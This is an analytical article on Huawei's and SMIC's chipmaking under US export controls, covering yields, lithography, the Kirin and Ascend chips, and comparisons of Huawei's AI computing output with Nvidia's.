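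For its finest layers, SMIC appears to use a method less sensitive to such errors. The machine prints widely spaced lines once. The factory coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line, and then removes the lines. The remaining film forms two lines in place of each original, and repeating the process turns two into four. A transistor's fins are the thin ridges of silicon that carry its current. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes fins 32 nm apart by starting with lines 128 nm apart.

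This produces long parallel stripes, so the factory has to expose the layer again to cut them into the shapes the design needs. If a machine can expose 240 wafers an hour and a layer needs three exposures, the machine finishes that layer on only 80 wafers an hour. TSMC can buy another machine, but SMIC can't easily get more of the best ones, so the extra exposures reduce the number of wafers it can make. Each extra step also adds a chance that a stray particle or a misplaced line will ruin a chip.

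SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a late version of its 7 nm process that uses some EUV. But in the layers Ahmad and Wagner compared, SMIC needed quadruple patterning, while TSMC needed only double. They judge SMIC's process to be costlier and less mature.

The machines are mostly foreign too. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML and stockpiled before the restrictions took effect.

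### How far the Kirin phone chips lag behind TSMC

Huawei's Kirin phone processors are the best evidence of what its foundries can make, because anyone can buy a phone and take it apart. The last flagship Kirin that TSMC made was the Kirin 9000, released in October 2020. Yole SystemPlus' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000 SoC* describes it as the first Chinese 5 nm phone processor to compete with those of Apple and Qualcomm.

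Huawei's next flagship processor arrived almost three years later, in the Mate 60 Pro. Huawei began selling the phone on 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, and did not say who had made the chip. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips, opened the phone and found that SMIC had made the chip using its N+2 process. The chip measured 107 square millimetres, only slightly more than the Kirin 9000's 105, even though SMIC's transistors took up more room. A few weeks later, Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

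TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's newer process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, which Huawei launched in November 2025. Huawei's latest model, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September 2026. Die photographs in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show two stacked chips. One commentator thinks they are a processor made with N+3 and its memory made with the older N+2, which would mean that SMIC's process didn't advance in 2026.

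| Kirin chip | Launch | Process | TSMC's first chip of the same class | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9000 | October 2020 | TSMC 5 nm | Apple A14, September 2020 | 1 month |
| 9000S | August 2023 | SMIC N+2 | Apple A12, September 2018 | 4 years 11 months |
| 9030 | November 2025 | SMIC N+3 | MediaTek Dimensity 1200, January 2021 | 4 years 10 months |
| 9050 Pro | September 2026 | SMIC N+3, with N+2 | MediaTek Dimensity 1200, January 2021 | 5 years 8 months |

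The last two rows may understate SMIC's lag, because TSMC's N6 arrived late. An earlier TSMC process, N7+, was about as dense, and Huawei used it for a Kirin chip in September 2019. Measured from that date, the Kirin 9030 was more than six years behind. SMIC still has no process as dense as TSMC's 5 nm, which has been on the market since 2020.

The controls probably caused most of this lag for Huawei, since it had been launching new chips within weeks of Apple. SMIC was already behind when the rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC left Huawei dependent on it. In spring 2020 SMIC was making a 14 nm Kirin for a cheap phone, about four and a half years after TSMC's first chips of that class. Nobody can know whether better tools would have let SMIC catch up, but it had ordered an EUV machine in 2018 that ASML never delivered.

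In use, Huawei's chips lag less in performance than in energy efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as three-year-old Android flagships. But its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 watt. Apple's core therefore does more than five times as much work per unit of energy. This gap comes from Huawei's designs as well as SMIC's process.

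### What a defect costs

A phone chip is small, which makes it forgiving. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies (the individual chips on the wafer) without a single defect is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. An AI die of about 6.65 square centimetres, roughly the size of the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, gives a yield of 51% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 14% at 0.3.

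Multiple patterning raises the defect density, D. If each extra pass added 0.002 defects per square centimetre, fifty extra passes would add 0.1 and reduce the yield of the AI die from 51% to 26%.

The cost of each chip depends on the price of the wafer it is cut from. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that TSMC charged $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for comparable processes. The midpoint of that range would put SMIC's price at about $13,550. The table applies both prices to the AI die and to the chip in the Mate 60 Pro.

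| | Phone die (1.07 cm²) | AI die (6.65 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a 30 cm wafer | about 596 | about 80 |
| Yield at D = 0.1 | 90% | 51% |
| Yield at D = 0.3 | 73% | 14% |
| Cost per good die, D = 0.1, $9,346 wafer | $17 | $227 |
| Cost per good die, D = 0.3, $9,346 wafer | $22 | $859 |
| Cost per good die, D = 0.3, $13,550 wafer | $31 | $1,245 |

Tripling the defects adds about a quarter to the cost of the phone die but makes the AI die almost four times as expensive. Huawei could therefore return to the phone market with a process that was still poorly suited to AI chips. The AI die's $1,245 cost is bearable because the processor sells for many thousands of dollars. The lost output is a bigger problem, because each wafer yields 11 good AI dies instead of 41.

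### Estimates of SMIC's yields

SMIC doesn't publish yields for these processes, and the available figures come from unnamed sources. In February 2024 the Financial Times put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's. Reuters reported in November 2024 that about 20% of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips worked. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield close to 40%, double the yield a year earlier.

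For a die of 6.65 square centimetres, a 20% yield implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre and a 40% yield implies 0.14. TSMC reported about 0.1 for its mature 7 nm process in 2020, so it too would have lost almost half of such large dies. If the 40% figure is right, SMIC's older process had come fairly close to TSMC's.

That assumption is doubtful. The 910C contains two dies, and the reports don't make clear whether "yield" refers to single dies or finished packages. If 20% of packages worked and Huawei hadn't tested the dies beforehand, about 45% of the dies were good. Some dies in Ascend chips also came from TSMC, through the deception described earlier, so their quality isn't evidence of how well SMIC makes chips. Chipmakers can also sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off, which raises the usable share above what the formula predicts.

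N+3's yields are probably worse, since its lines are finer. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expects "significant yield challenges" from its tightly spaced wiring. American Affairs reports that SMIC has been under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs and that yields were often low and inconsistent. A foundry under that pressure may accept yields that a purely commercial one would not.

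SMIC may not remain the only Chinese foundry that can do this. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed it to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its competitor Hua Hong. Production at Hua Hong would add capacity and make controls aimed only at SMIC less effective.

### The memory bottleneck

CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, concludes that China can't make processors or memory at the quality and volume it needs. A memory shortage can leave finished AI processors unused in a warehouse.

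To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer grinds memory dies very thin, runs thousands of vertical connections through them and stacks them eight or twelve high. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks work, but at 93% only 56% do. A newcomer that is nearly as good as Samsung at each step can therefore still lose far more of its output.

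Huawei stockpiled memory before the American ban of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the company had acquired about 13 million memory stacks before the ban, most of them from Samsung. Each Ascend 910C chip uses eight, so the stockpile was enough for roughly 1.6 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, to produce around two million stacks in 2026, less than a sixth of the stockpile. Both numbers are outside estimates, and smuggled memory could add to the supply.

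Huawei has also begun designing its own memory. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 family is the first to use it. Huawei announced that the memory in its 950DT would hold 144 gigabytes and move 4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, has 141 gigabytes and moves 4.8 terabytes a second. The gap between these specifications is small, but Huawei has revealed little about how it produces the memory or in what quantity. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, which suggests that supply may still be a bottleneck.

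Huawei has much less trouble getting ordinary phone memory. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some Kirin 9030 phones and Samsung memory, about one generation ahead, in others. Samsung has made that newer type in volume only since 2022, so Huawei can't have bought it before the 2020 cut-off. The teardown doesn't show whether Huawei got the Samsung memory under licence or by another route.

### LogicFolding and the Tau scaling law

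In May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, proposed measuring progress in chips by how quickly signals get through them rather than by how small their transistors are. She called this the Tau scaling law. She acknowledged that Huawei's chips had reached a "saturation stage" after the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore’s Law in Chip Industry*.

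Tau (τ) is the engineers' symbol for a delay. For a bare wire, it is roughly resistance times capacitance, and both grow with length, so the delay grows with the square of the length. A wire 20% shorter has 36% less delay, and one 70% shorter has 91% less. The savings in a real chip are smaller because designers put amplifiers along long wires. The "law" is better understood as a design goal than as an observed regularity. Huawei says it has applied the principle to 381 chip designs over six years, All About Industries reports.

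Huawei's main new technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two dies instead of one, then places them face to face and joins them with tiny vertical connections. The Kirin 9050 Pro has around 50 million of these connections, spaced 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre apart, and 10–15% of them carry signals. According to Huawei's own measurements, summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), transistor density rose by about 55%, and power use at equal performance fell by 66% in the AI unit, 58% in the graphics unit and 41% in the main processor core.

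The density figure counts both layers but only one layer's area. It rose from 155 million transistors per square millimetre to 238 million, which is 119 million for each layer. Per square millimetre of silicon that SMIC has to process, density therefore fell by 23%. (Huawei's 155 million for the older chip is higher than Ahmad and Wagner's 113.4 million because they count differently.)

Lower voltage can also explain most of the power saving, without shorter wires. A circuit's power use is roughly proportional to the number of active parts, their frequency and the square of the voltage. Huawei's AI unit did the same 29 trillion operations a second at a 63% lower frequency, so it must have had about 2.7 times as many parts at work, and those two changes cancel out. The voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, and the square of that ratio is 0.42, so the lower voltage alone would cut power use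 by 58%. Shorter wires and other improvements would then account for a cut of only about a fifth in the remaining power. Any designer can save power by running more silicon more slowly, though stacking makes room for the extra silicon inside a phone.

Independent engineers disagree about how much of this is new. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* finds "little new here" and points to rising costs, heat and the need for new design software. Ahmad and Wagner take the idea more seriously. AMD, the American chip designer, already stacks memory under or over its processors, but Ahmad and Wagner say Huawei plans to split the processor's own circuits between layers, which could make it faster as well as denser.

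The first product seems to fall short of that plan. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes a teardown that found the lower die was mostly cache (the processor's fast memory) and input and output circuits. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) compares the design to AMD's stacked cache but calls the results impressive. Bernstein, an investment research firm quoted by IT之家, estimates that the chip narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three.

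Stacking can make up for some of the density and speed that SMIC can't get from finer lines. It can't make up for a lack of wafers, because each Kirin 9050 Pro needs two dies of 1.21 square centimetres. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 70% of such dies are good. If the factory bonds whole wafers together, it can't remove the bad dies first, so only 48% of the pairs work, the same as for a single die of twice the size. That method requires dies of exactly the same size, which these are, but Huawei hasn't said which method it uses. For now, Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones. The standard Mate 90 still has a Kirin 9030 (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*).

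Huawei's competitors can also stack chips, and they can make them with better processes. Huawei aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031. When Ahmad and Wagner applied the same counting method to an AMD chip due in 2026, they got 460 million. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that Huawei's AI chips should not get stacking until the Ascend 990, around 2030.

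### China's own lithography machines

Stacking leaves SMIC dependent on its ASML machines, which need parts and servicing that a future rule could cut off. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older machines running. Chinese suppliers account for more than 40% of China's purchases of both etching and thin-film deposition equipment. Their share of lithography purchases was only 18% in 2025, mostly for machines that make simpler chips.

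In July 2026 Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, began producing immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC needs for 7 nm chips. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships around 130 a year. Aishengna's first machines are going to SMIC and two other manufacturers for testing. Some critical parts still come from Japan. Since September 2025 SMIC has also been testing a related machine, which the Financial Times compared to an ASML model from 2008.

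Forecasts for these machines differ widely. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had predicted a month earlier that commercial-scale production would begin only in the mid-2030s. Five machines on trial are not commercial-scale production, so the forecast could still be right. The bank UBS expects high-volume production within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Even a mediocre machine would be valuable to SMIC if the company lost access to ASML's machines.

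EUV is much further off. In early 2025, a team in Shenzhen, part of a programme that Huawei coordinates, completed a prototype that generates EUV light, but the machine has not yet produced a working chip. One of the hardest parts is making the light bright enough. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a 15-watt source that the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled in October. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, and ASML's production machines produce about 600 watts. If speed depended only on brightness, a machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour at 600 watts would expose five at 15 watts.

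Announcements of new Chinese chipmaking tools have a poor record. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE presented a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023, but no factory has put it to use. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), suspects that publicity about prototypes is partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

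Beijing wants chips from its EUV machine by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. A first working chip can come years before reliable mass production, so these dates conflict less than they seem to. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, and the first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. If China also took 13 years from its 2025 prototype, it would reach that stage in 2038. China could be faster, since it knows that the technology works and has hired former ASML engineers, but it also has to replace suppliers that ASML could buy from.

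## How much AI computing power Huawei can supply

The computing power a chipmaker supplies depends on how many chips it makes, how fast each one is, and how much of that speed its customers can use:

computing power supplied = number of chips × speed per chip × share of the speed put to use

A company whose chips are half as fast as a rival's can supply the same computing power if it makes twice as many and customers can use them equally well. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, Huawei makes fewer of them, and customers probably can't use them as well.

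### The speed of one chip

AI chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Developers train models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and increasingly use 4-bit numbers to run them. The table gives speeds in petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations per second. The Huawei figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and from Glenn Lockwood's notes on Ascend, which draw on Huawei's technical papers. The Nvidia figures are the company's own, and those for Rubin Ultra date from March 2025.

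| Chip | Date | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.8 (16-bit) | – | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 17 | 50 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
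| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | late 2027 | 35 | 100 | 32 |

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by much less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. In early 2027, a Rubin chip should do 8-bit arithmetic almost nine times as fast as a 960DT, but move data only 2.3 times as fast. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a model answers questions, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. Huawei's chips are therefore closer to Nvidia's for running models than for training them.

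Huawei sells two versions of each chip for this reason. The PR version has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for recommendation systems and for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The DT version has faster memory for writing the answer and for training.

Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same work. Its Atlas 350 card, which contains a 950PR, draws up to 600 watts and reaches 0.8 petaflops with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 draws up to 1,400 watts and reaches 5 petaflops, which is about 2.7 times as many calculations per watt.

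### Checking the seventeenfold gap

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire compared the two companies' published plans. He found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

The fivefold gap depends on measuring the two chips with numbers of different lengths. McGuire used the TPP score from the American export rules, which is a chip's speed times the length of the numbers in bits. The B300 scores 60,000 with 4-bit numbers (15,000 × 4) and the 910C scores 12,800 with 16-bit numbers (800 × 16), a ratio of 4.7. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the B300 is only about three times as fast. Epoch AI also found a threefold gap between the 910C and the B200, an earlier Nvidia chip.

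The seventeenfold gap is easier to confirm. Dividing Rubin Ultra's 35 petaflops by the Ascend 960's 2 gives about 17. Huawei's own marketing implies the same ratio for the previous year's chips. Jia reports in *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* that Huawei said its Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned Rubin system. But the Atlas has 8,192 chips and the Nvidia system has 72, or about 114 times as many, so each Rubin chip must be about 17 times as fast as an Ascend 950.

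In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960, which Fortune (2025) had reported would arrive in the fourth quarter of 2027. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960PR's 4-bit speed is also double what Huawei had planned (Shilov, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, 2026).

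McGuire had predicted that Huawei would not make a chip better than Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, until the end of 2027. Huawei's 960DT should arrive three quarters earlier than that, with the same 8-bit speed as the H200 and twice its memory bandwidth. In late 2027 Nvidia's lead in 8-bit speed would still be seventeenfold, but its lead in 4-bit speed would be about twelvefold instead of the 25-fold implied by Huawei's old plan. The new schedule therefore helps Huawei more in running models than in training them.

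The next chip, the Ascend 970, is due in 2028 and fits this pattern. In 2025 Huawei promised 4 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and 8 with 4-bit numbers. Huawei now promises 3.6 and 14. The 980, planned for 2029, is supposed to double both figures.

Huawei has met its release dates more reliably than its specifications. It had promised the 950PR chip for the first quarter of 2026 and began selling the Atlas 350, a card that uses it, on 20 March. But the card reaches 1.56 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, 22% less than the 2 petaflops Huawei had announced. The Ascend 950 has 36 processing units, and only 28 of them are active in this card. Huawei also sells versions with 32 and 36 active units, perhaps because many chips come out of the factory with faulty units.

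McGuire's prediction that the 950 would be weaker than the 910C was right for 16-bit arithmetic. Even the fastest 950DT reaches only 0.55 petaflops, about a third less than the 910C. He suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make powerful chips and that TSMC might have made most or even all of the earlier ones. This is possible, but Huawei may also have given up some 16-bit speed to add 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C lacked.

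### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 AI chips. The lowest is an internal US government estimate of Huawei's production capacity, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, which reports that others expected 700,000 or more when they included dies made by TSMC. According to McGuire, people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000.

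Estimates of Huawei's output for the same year can differ widely because some count dies and others count finished chips. Each 910C needs two dies as well as memory. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory.

The plans for 2026 are also easy to misread, because the reported targets for different chips probably shouldn't be added together. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei wanted to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025 (The Japan Times). It planned up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend models, including dies already in stock (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). At two dies per chip, that is enough for 800,000 chips. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a target of about 750,000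 of the newer 950PR. Making both the 910Cs and the 950PRs would take 2.7 million dies, so Huawei probably replaced much of the planned 910C production with the newer chip.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American officials | 200,000 chips | – |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 chips | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 chips | – |
| Others cited by Rhodium Group | 700,000 chips or more | – |
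| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 of the 910C | 600,000 of the 910C, up to 1.6 million dies in all |
| Target reported by Tom's Hardware | – | 750,000 of the 950PR |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 chips | 1 million chips |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 chips | 2 million chips |

We can check these numbers against Huawei's revenue. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expected about $12 billion in 2026, according to unnamed people cited in Wu's Financial Times report, *Sources*. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a machine with 384 of the 910C chips, costs $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including the networking. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy about 350,000 chips. Sales of 200,000 chips would mean an average of more than $37,000 each, which seems too high. Sales of 800,000 would mean about $9,400 each, which is possible only if many were cheaper models.

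The same check for 2026 gives about a million chips. The 950PR cost around 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and more than 80,000 later, or roughly $10,000 on average. Selling 750,000 of them would bring in about $7.5 billion, and the remaining $4.5 billion would come from about 210,000 910Cs. This estimate assumes that the 910C's price has not changed and that Huawei meets its target, but it is close to McGuire's median case.

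Factory capacity may not be what limits production. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and expected memory to be the limit. Making 1.6 million good Ascend dies a year would take only about 4,200 wafers a month if each wafer has room for 80 dies and 40% of them work, or about 12,000 if 14% work.

SMIC would have plenty of spare capacity by either calculation. But Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has said that China's advanced factories can't meet the demand for phone chips and AI chips at the same time. A lower estimate of capacity would explain this. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of raising production at 7 nm and 5 nm fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that SMIC started with only about 20,000. At that level and with poor yields, AI chips could take up more than half the capacity.

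### The dies TSMC made

According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, years after American rules had cut Huawei off. Front companies had ordered them on Huawei's behalf. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so there were enough for almost 1.5 million chips, about four times the number that Huawei's 2025 revenue suggests it sold that year.

Huawei's estimated stockpile of memory was large enough for all its TSMC dies, so the company could have assembled well over a million AI chips without any dies from SMIC. However, some of the TSMC dies went into the older 910B, and others were probably lost in assembly.

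This makes Huawei's output in 2025 a poor measure of what China can manufacture. Many of the dies came from a foundry that uses the restricted chipmaking tools. Crediting them to SMIC would make the controls on those tools appear to have failed. Rhodium Group blames much of the confusion about China's capacity on how long the United States took to discover the diversion.

The diversion also gives a rough idea of how much the restrictions limited Huawei's chip supply. Huawei secretly bought about 1.5 million dies a year from TSMC, which did not know who the customer was. With TSMC cut off again, Huawei's plan for 2026 was for at most 1.6 million dies from SMIC and its stockpile combined. If Huawei had been able to order openly from TSMC, it could probably have bought many more, made on better processes than 7 nm.

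SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out around the middle of 2026. If they did, production since then is a better test of the controls, but Huawei doesn't publish it. The closest thing to an official figure is a count of the 384-chip machines Huawei has deployed, which was more than 300 by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026)). A thousand fully equipped machines hold 384,000 chips. That total is consistent with even fairly low estimates of production over the 18 months since the launch, unless Huawei sold many more 910C chips in ordinary servers.

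### Many weaker chips in one machine

A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide it among many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Nvidia joins 72 of its chips in one rack through fast copper links and connects the racks through a slower network. Huawei uses optical links to extend the fast network across many racks, so that hundreds or thousands of chips share memory and work much like one computer.

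Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 was the first large example. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated its electricity use and compared it with that of the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's best system at the time.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Electricity use | about 559 kW | about 145 kW | 3.9 |
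| Electricity per petaflop | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix is 1.7 times as fast but needs 3.9 times as much electricity, or 2.3 times as much per calculation. This could make a system unattractive in the United States, where data centres often wait years for a power connection. It matters less in China, which McGuire considers at least equal to the United States in electricity generation. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run the CloudMatrix all year costs about $390,000, less than 5% of its purchase price.

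The larger drawback of this approach is the number of chips it needs. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed for up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Huawei plans to combine 64 of these machines into a cluster of 524,288 chips, which would use about two-thirds of the 800,000 chips in the 2026 plan that Bloomberg reported. In July 2026 the company showed a working version with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full size, according to *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出* (董, 2026).

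Huawei is also trying to reduce the electricity used by the links between its chips. The Atlas 960E, due in the second half of 2027, connects 4,096 chips with 5,500 optical units placed close to the processors, replacing 48,000 conventional optical modules. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. Nvidia has less electricity to save this way because its chips are individually more powerful and need fewer such links.

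### The share of the speed put to use

Engineers measure a cluster's efficiency by the share of its theoretical speed that goes into the model's calculations. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. The share usually falls as a cluster grows, because more chips have to wait for one another and failures become more common.

At its September 2026 conference, Huawei said that its new connections raise the share of computing power put to use in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35% (李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If that is right, 100,000 chips can do as much work as 175,000 did before. Better networking would then be an appealing way around the limits on Huawei's factories, because it adds computing power without requiring more chips.

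The claim needs independent testing. In another speech at the same event, Huawei put the improvement at 2.75 times instead of 1.75, based on a simulation comparing machines of about 4,000 chips with ordinary eight-chip servers (杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). Eight-chip servers are an easy comparison, since Nvidia already links 72 chips in a rack.

Software affects the share too. Researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, less than the 80% expected from its specifications. Outside programmers have been improving Nvidia's software, CUDA, for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has just over 5,000 active developers a month, and 61% of them now work outside the company. DeepSeek has released tools that let programmers use the same code on both companies' chips, which should make switching easier.

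### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

The low and high cases for 2026 combine the three factors. The low case assumes that Huawei makes 400,000 chips, no more than the highest figure its insiders gave for 2025, and that customers use 20% of the chips' speed. The high case uses McGuire's figure of 2 million chips, half 910Cs and half 950s, and Huawei's own figure of 35% for the share of speed used. For Nvidia, it uses McGuire's assumption of 6.75 million chips, a fifth of them the newest model, and a 40% share of speed used. Speeds are for 8-bit numbers, except the 910C's, which is for 16-bit numbers.

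| | Huawei, low | Huawei, high | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | 400,000 | 2,000,000 | 6,750,000 |
| Average petaflops per chip | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| Total (million petaflops) | 0.36 | 1.8 | 50 |
| Share put to use | 20% | 35% | 40% |
| Usable (million petaflops) | 0.07 | 0.63 | 20 |
| Compared with Nvidia | 0.4% | 3% | – |

Even in the high case, Huawei supplies only about 3% as much usable computing power as Nvidia. This figure depends partly on how many Rubin chips Nvidia delivers in 2026. If Nvidia delivers none and makes older chips instead, the figure rises to almost 5%. McGuire, who did not account for the share of computing power put to use, calculated about 4% for 2026 in his high case and under 3% in his median case.

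Huawei is also far behind Nvidia in AI revenue. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026 (虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026)), more than seven times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in the whole year. If Nvidia kept up that pace for a year, Huawei's expected AI chip revenue would be about 3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

McGuire wants to keep the controls, which might bias him against Huawei, but his high case is generous to the company. His forecast for 2027 was less generous because it assumed Huawei would make only Ascend 950s that year. He expected Huawei's output to fall to 2% of Nvidia's in the high case and 1% in the median case. If half of Huawei's chips were 960s, which are twice as fast, those shares would rise to 3% and 1.5%. In the high case, the faster schedule would roughly offset Nvidia's progress for a year, but it wouldn't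 bring Huawei much closer to Nvidia.

Including Google and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, would make the American lead somewhat larger. McGuire estimates that Google's 2025 output provided 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Cambricon would add about 12% to Huawei's high-case total if it made the 300,000 chips it hoped to sell in 2026.

Nvidia supplies the whole world while Huawei mainly supplies China, so a more relevant comparison is with what Chinese customers might have bought from Nvidia without the controls. China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls took effect. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 10 million petaflops before losses in use, and Huawei's 0.36 to 1.8 million petaflops would replace between 4% and 18% of it.

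That probably exaggerates the shortfall. American cloud companies now spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, so China's share of Nvidia's sales might have fallen even without the restrictions. McGuire replies that Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get the chips. If China's share would have been 10%, Huawei could replace between 7% and 36% of the lost supply. Chinese developers also get computing power from other sources, including smuggled and rented chips, so their shortage is smaller than Huawei's shortfall.

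### Demand at home and abroad

In autumn 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend production was still far from meeting demand in China and urged suppliers to work faster and make more. The 910C had sold out by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Rising prices suggest that the shortage is real, though more expensive memory also explains a large part of the increase.

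Xu also said that, by Huawei's own data, Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible for legal sales. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell limited numbers of the H200 to some Chinese customers since February 2026, and those sales brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or under $0.9 billion. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue averages $3 billion a quarter. But because Nvidia can hardly sell anything in China, Huawei's lead is weak evidence of which chip customers would choose if both were freely available.

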